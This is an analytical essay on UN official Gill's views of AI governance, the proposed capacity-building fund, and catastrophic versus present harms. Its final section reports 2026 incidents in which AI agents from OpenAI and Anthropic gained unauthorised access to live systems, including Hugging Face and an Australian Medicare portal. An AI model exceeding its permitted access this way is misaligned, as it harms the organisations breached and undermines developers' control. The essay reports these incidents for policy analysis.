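The most detailed design for the fund is in a report that Guterres sent to the General Assembly in July 2025, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in the lowest tier, "AI nascent", have little expertise, weak infrastructure and usually no national AI strategy. In the next tier, "AI experimenters", universities or government institutions have basic computing and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move from the lowest tier to the next within two to four years.

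A $3 billion fund divided among 85 countries would provide about $35 million each, or $9 million to $18 million a year. At the lower figure of $1 billion, each country would get about $12 million in total. The average is a reasonable guide because, according to the report, the minimum amount each country needs is likely to be similar at first. The money would have to cover skills, data, models and a national strategy as well as compute.

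Suppose a country spends $10 million of its share on chips, at an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its part of the servers and networking. It would get 200 chips, enough to adapt models of the size Gill recommends and run them for many users. All 85 countries together would have 17,000, far more than African researchers have now, by GeekWire's figure. But GeekWire also describes companies using clusters of millions of chips, so the fund would not bring any of these countries near the frontier. Guterres's report does not claim it would. Its aim, in the Advisory Body's phrase, is to "put a floor under the AI divide".

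The larger practical problem is the continuing cost. Chips wear out or become obsolete within several years, electricity bills continue, and the report says that skills need constant updating. Yet the fund it proposes would close once it had met its goals. The report assumes that countries will qualify for development loans by then, which may be optimistic for those that already have heavy debts. For the poorest countries, it suggests a small amount of local computing supplemented by cloud services. This is cheaper, but it would often mean paying companies in the zip codes that Gill complained about.

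### Money, leverage and rules

So far the UN has only asked for the $3 billion. Guterres's report criticises other initiatives for announcing money without identifying where it will come from, such as a $60 billion African fund declared in early 2025. The same criticism now applies to his own proposal. One of the report's ideas is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The report cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But that took almost two decades, and passengers have to pay the charge, whereas technology companies could decline to donate.

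The UN replies that the fund is an investment, not charity, because regions that gain AI tools will become new markets. This gives companies a reason to want the fund to exist, but each has less reason to contribute, since it can sell to the new customers whether or not it paid.

A harder objection is that a seat or a training centre gives a country no power over AI companies. Chatham House concludes that the UN's process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China, though it could help other countries agree on common technical standards. At a meeting of G20 digital ministers in Cape Town in September 2025, the United States rejected the proposed declaration, and Research ICT Africa reports that the chair issued a statement instead. Gill has not offered a solution. In May 2026, he acknowledged that the UN has limited resources for an enormous challenge, but said that the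 alternative was to leave AI to market forces and geopolitical competition.

Others have looked for leverage in purchasing. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that companies should have to agree, as a condition of sale, that her government can cut off access to their models in an emergency. A company could do without Barbados as a customer, but it would find it harder to refuse several dozen countries that made the same demand together. Chatham House recommends coalitions that pool computing, and participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such groups could also buy together, which would make Gill's networked approach a source of bargaining power.

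Training can also become a substitute for rules. In their *Joint statement* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance asked the Global Dialogue for more than courses and equipment. They wanted an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights. The UN answers that capacity makes regulation possible. The Next Web (2026) reports the Scientific Panel's warning that poorer countries may be unable to inspect or audit the systems they depend on, and according to Guterres's report, basic capacity would equip legislators and regulators to write effective laws. Gill does not offer training in place of rules, since he also told ANI that the world must cooperate on guardrails.

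The answer is convincing only if the training serves the regulators. Guterres's report suggests companies could offer poorer countries cheap services, such as computing credits or AI courses, in return for access to new markets and a supply of skilled workers. Officials who learn about AI on one supplier's products may find it harder to regulate that supplier, and the company would then be deciding what is good for them. The report does include an advisory group meant to prevent commercial interests from dominating the fund, and says recipient countries should have representatives on the steering committee.

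### The fund in late 2026

Member states never agreed to create the fund. In the Global Digital Compact they only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, an official progress page, lists a single milestone, the submission of his report. In July 2026 Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. In late November, when the Bridgetown summit called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity, the UN's news service still described the fund as something Guterres had proposed.

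A smaller UN fund, the Digital Cooperation Fund, already exists. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2025), UN organisations carry out cross-border projects on AI governance, data and open-source software. Gill's office chairs the steering committee and makes the final decision when the members cannot agree. The other members also come from the UN, so recipient governments have no seat, which is odd given Gill's objection to outsiders deciding what is good for others. The larger proposed fund would give these governments a seat, but Guterres's successor will have to raise the money.

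## The May 2026 Seattle keynote: catastrophic risk and present harms

Gill's Seattle speech of 15 May 2026, in which he complained about zip codes, also contains one of his plainest judgements of how dangerous AI is. GeekWire reports that he called AI a "relatively minor risk" for now but warned that it could become a "systemic risk". The article is a journalist's summary with a few quotations, and it is unclear from it what he was comparing AI with. He may have meant other global dangers, such as climate change, or what AI itself could become. The organisers' page, Seattle University's *Ethics and Tech Conference 2026* (2026), gives the theme as technology, energy and security, which probably influenced his choice of examples.

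### How a minor risk could become systemic

In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the links between institutions until the whole system stops working. Gill named several ways AI could cause a similar breakdown.

Gill warned that AI could soon get past cyber defences. Banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software, and finding an unknown flaw in it has traditionally taken skilled people a long time. An attacker with a model that finds such flaws quickly could break into thousands of organisations before any of them has installed a fix.

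Gill said that AI could also make wars more likely and harder to stop by "setting us off on escalation ladders that we cannot control". An escalation ladder is the series of steps by which two sides in a crisis answer each other with increasing force. Leaders can stop between steps if they have time to think, but they lose that time if software recommends or takes the next step within seconds. Gill returned to a risk from his 2020 essay, that AI could lower the threshold for conflict, and said that it could make it unclear who is accountable under humanitarian law.

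Finally, deepfakes and misinformation could destroy trust. If people cannot tell what is real, Gill said, "we lose this shared sense of an understanding of facts". Guterres added in July, in a speech transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, that people can also dismiss authentic evidence as fake. Deepfakes can therefore do damage even if nobody believes them. This loss of trust could also worsen a military crisis, since a government that doubts every video of an attack will find it harder to establish what happened before it responds.

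People can cause all of these dangers by misusing AI or relying on it too much, even if the AI has no aims of its own. Gill also discussed the harm that AI's use of energy, water and minerals is already causing. He said that energy demand was threatening national climate targets and that the burden fell disproportionately on low-income countries.

### Why he cited Mythos

GeekWire reports that Gill cited the global response to Mythos as an example of the need for international governance. The American company Anthropic had declined to release the model to the general public because of the cybersecurity risk. GeekWire does not report how Gill argued from this example.

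The argument appears to be that a flaw in widely used software is a danger in almost every country, yet Anthropic alone decided who could first use Mythos to look for such flaws. UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, reported that the company gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions, without a government mandate or international oversight. A hospital outside this group had to wait for others to repair the software it used.

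Maria Ressa, one of the Scientific Panel's chairs, told the Global Dialogue in July that AI's ability to find software flaws can be used to fix them or to exploit them, and that nobody can guarantee which use will prevail. She said that about three months earlier a frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a video program whose code had run five million times without anyone noticing the error. She did not name the model, though the timing fits Mythos.

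The Mythos case is a good argument for international authority, but Gill leaves regulation to each state. A law passed in Kenya or Chile would not have changed Anthropic's list, and the Global Dialogue has no power to change it. Even Britain, which has a government institute for testing such models, reportedly had no access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, before its release (City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*). But Anthropic acted quickly and gave up revenue to do so. An international body that needed the consent of 193 governments would probably still have been discussing the list when other developers caught up.

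### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Gill's worries have changed less than a comparison of single interviews suggests. In Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, from June 2023, he said he was most concerned about the "rushed deployment" of AI without enough thought for context and governance. He feared that biased or incomplete data would lead to bad decisions about prisoners and patients. He also mentioned jobs, disinformation and threats to democracy. That September he told Peltz he worried about a course that "deludes us about what AI is capable of" and concentrates technological and economic power in a few hands.

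In 2024 he spoke more about relations between countries. At the World Economic Forum in January he warned that leaving out the Global South would deepen existing distrust and have geopolitical consequences (GZERO Media's *AI is an opportunity to build trust with the Global South*). By July he was warning of a Cold War over AI.

In February 2026, around the time of the Delhi summit, Gill returned to harms within societies. He spoke to ANI about exclusion, bias, inequality, children's well-being and lost jobs, New Kerala reported. In an interview with NDTV shortly before the summit, *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*, he said that software companies were already seeing efficiencies of 20 to 40 per cent in the human work of coding, and that India's call-centre workers were especially exposed. This emphasis came partly from the setting, since Indian reporters asked about Indian jobs.

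He also approved of a similar change in the AI summits, telling NDTV of the Delhi summit that "the aperture has widened from extreme risk to impact". Oweke describes the summits' focus moving from frontier model safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 and a network of safety institutes at Seoul in 2024 to investment at Paris in 2025 and the Global South at Delhi. Guterres represented the UN at Bletchley, where he called for global oversight based on the UN Charter and human rights (UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023)). Gill was active in Paris, but IDN-InDepthNews wrote that the UN appeared powerless to steer the conversation there.

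The Seattle speech was therefore a partial return to security as a theme, but it did not last. At the opening of the Global Dialogue on 6 July, Gill spoke briefly about including more countries, grounding the discussion in evidence and continuing it in New York. He named no severe risk, though others did in the same session. Guterres said that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", and Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's other chair, called the present path "seriously dangerous". However, brief ceremonial remarks are weak evidence of anyone's priorities.

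On 2 September, apparently also in 2026, Gill told an audience at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania that there are "no dystopias or utopias" and that a wise path lies "between the hype and the horror". He said some people would like the public to fall into one of these traps. This is close to his 2023 worry about delusion. His office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, arranged a programme with a similar emphasis for its Digital Cooperation Day on 21 September. Gill introduced the themes of science, policy and capacity, and the morning included a talk with a campaigner for child safety and a session on the future of work.

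### The missed opening of the 1950s

In the TIME interview, Gill based his warning of a Cold War on a historical comparison. He said governments missed a chance to prevent an arms race during disarmament talks in London in the mid-1950s, and took steps only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, "almost as emergency measures". He wanted countries to act on AI before a similar crisis. He asked only for a "bare minimum of collaboration" that would create habits of working together and balance some of the competition.

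Five powers held the London talks in a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of a British and French plan to cut armed forces and eventually ban nuclear weapons. That September the United States put its earlier proposals on hold, and the chance of an agreement was lost. Historians still disagree about how sincere the Soviet offer was.

The comparison is a useful warning that goodwill can be short-lived. Gill saw an opportunity for cooperation in 2024, but it had narrowed by February 2026, when the United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members.

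It is weaker as an account of how to prevent an arms race, because the race had already begun by 1955, when the Soviet Union had had the bomb for six years. A better parallel for a technology at an early stage might be the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. Gill did say that there had been two or three missed chances in the 1940s and 1950s. According to the research that Hatz reviews, the Baruch Plan failed amid Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty and excessive secrecy, and the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other countries could see an AI agreement proposed by the current leaders in the same way.

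Verification was also a problem in 1955, when the Soviet Union conceded in its proposal that inspectors might not detect weapons made in secret. Gill argued in 2019 that AI is even harder to inspect, so by his own reasoning the opportunity in the 2020s is narrower than the missed opportunity of 1955 that he regrets.

Hatz also reports an argument that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in restraint. If that is right, the treaty depended on fear because goodwill was not enough, and Gill is asking governments to do something they did not manage in the case he knows best. He seems to accept part of this, since he told NDTV that the world is not ready for an AI equivalent of that treaty. The modest habits of cooperation he asked for are more realistic, and the narrow deal between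 the United States and China on AI incidents is roughly the minimum he had in mind.

### Loss of control, and what deserves priority

Gill does not mention human extinction in his known public remarks. In 2019 he wrote about humans losing control of weapons. On general-purpose AI, he came closest to the subject in a lecture in Delhi on 16 February 2026. According to ThePrint's *AI both ‘idiot’ and ‘savant’, can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026), the risks he listed included inscrutable model behaviour and unknowns such as superintelligent AGI (artificial general intelligence that exceeds human abilities). He listed these unknowns after fraying social bonds and the mental decline that may follow from depending on AI.

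When NDTV asked about machines taking over, Gill answered, "My worry really is not about robots taking over humanity." He was more concerned that people would lose connection with one another and with real problems. His view of the technology helps explain this. He told the Delhi audience that AI relies on "statistical tricks, not real understanding", and gave the example of a system that is trained on sharp wildlife photographs and mistakes blurred backgrounds for animals.

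This is a weak reason for setting the danger aside, because a system can break into a computer or ignore an instruction without understanding the world as a person does. Gill himself noted in the same lecture that within a year AI had gone from working alone for ten minutes to working alone for hours, and would soon manage days or weeks. The longer a system works without supervision, the more damage it can do before anyone notices a mistake.

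Critics who focus on catastrophe could reasonably say that Gill gives severe risks too little weight. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, criticises the Paris summit for choosing "boosterism" over the gravity of a future with artificial general intelligence. The criticism applies to Gill to the extent that he welcomed the same change of focus at Delhi. His position at the UN does not oblige him to be so reserved. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity" and called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, The Peninsula reported.

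Gill's defenders can answer that attention to present harms brings in countries whose help the world will also need against severe risks. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an article on the Bletchley summit, makes part of this case. It attributes the turn towards existential risk partly to the influence of American technology companies, and calls it a barrier to deeper work on misinformation and threats to democracy. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Global Dialogue, told UN News that developing countries worry about falling too far behind to recover (Global Issues). A government with that worry has little reason to join talks that deal only with the dangers of models it does not have.

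Present harms can also be grave, and "relatively minor" would be the wrong description for the people affected. Ressa told the Dialogue that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of seven to nine million people in Eritrea and Ethiopia, had turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". She also described a 14-year-old boy who died after months of conversation with a chatbot.

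The claim about cooperation is harder to establish. Gill said that more than 170 countries were represented in Geneva, far more than attended Bletchley. But every UN member had an invitation, so the turnout is weak evidence that the choice of topics attracted them, and they have not yet agreed on anything about severe risks. Smaller countries also do not always need a discussion of present harms to draw them in, since the Barbadian demand for a power to cut off AI models in an emergency is itself about control.

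A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would have the Dialogue include harms identified by affected communities in its lists of risks, and also make room for very serious conversations about catastrophic and existential risks without letting private interests dominate those conversations. Gill's approach doesn't rule this out, but he has done much more to address the harms communities identify than to make room for conversations about catastrophic and existential risks.

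### The agent incidents of 2026

"Minor now, systemic later" is a forecast, and evidence on it soon appeared. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that frontier models already posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, and that biological risks and serious risks from AI autonomy might follow. Amodei has a commercial interest in describing his company's models as powerful, but the incidents that companies disclosed over the following months support his warning about autonomy.

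In July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic said its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations (Gizmodo). Fortune (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most of the cases dated from May or June, around the time Gill spoke in Seattle, so he could hardly have known of them.

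The most serious incident for a government was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

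Gill was right if we judge by the damage, because none of these incidents spread from one institution to the next in the way "systemic" implies. His warning that AI could soon get past cyber defences also proved correct, and sooner than many in his audience probably expected.

The damage done is a poor measure of this kind of risk, however. An agent that enters a health portal and does little harm has still shown that it can enter, and the harm next time depends on what it finds there and what it is trying to do. Many developers download software from Hugging Face, so a more destructive intrusion there could have spread widely. The incidents also involved AI agents going beyond what their developers intended, with no attacker directing them, a danger missing from Gill's account in Seattle.

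They also bear on how much warning governments will get. Gill does not treat a minor risk as a reason to wait. At Lehigh he argued for acting before AI causes serious harm, because regulation of social media had often come too late. But governments can act early only if they hear about small failures promptly, and Australia's government did not learn of the June breach until September. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can require a company to tell a country that one of the company's agents has broken in.
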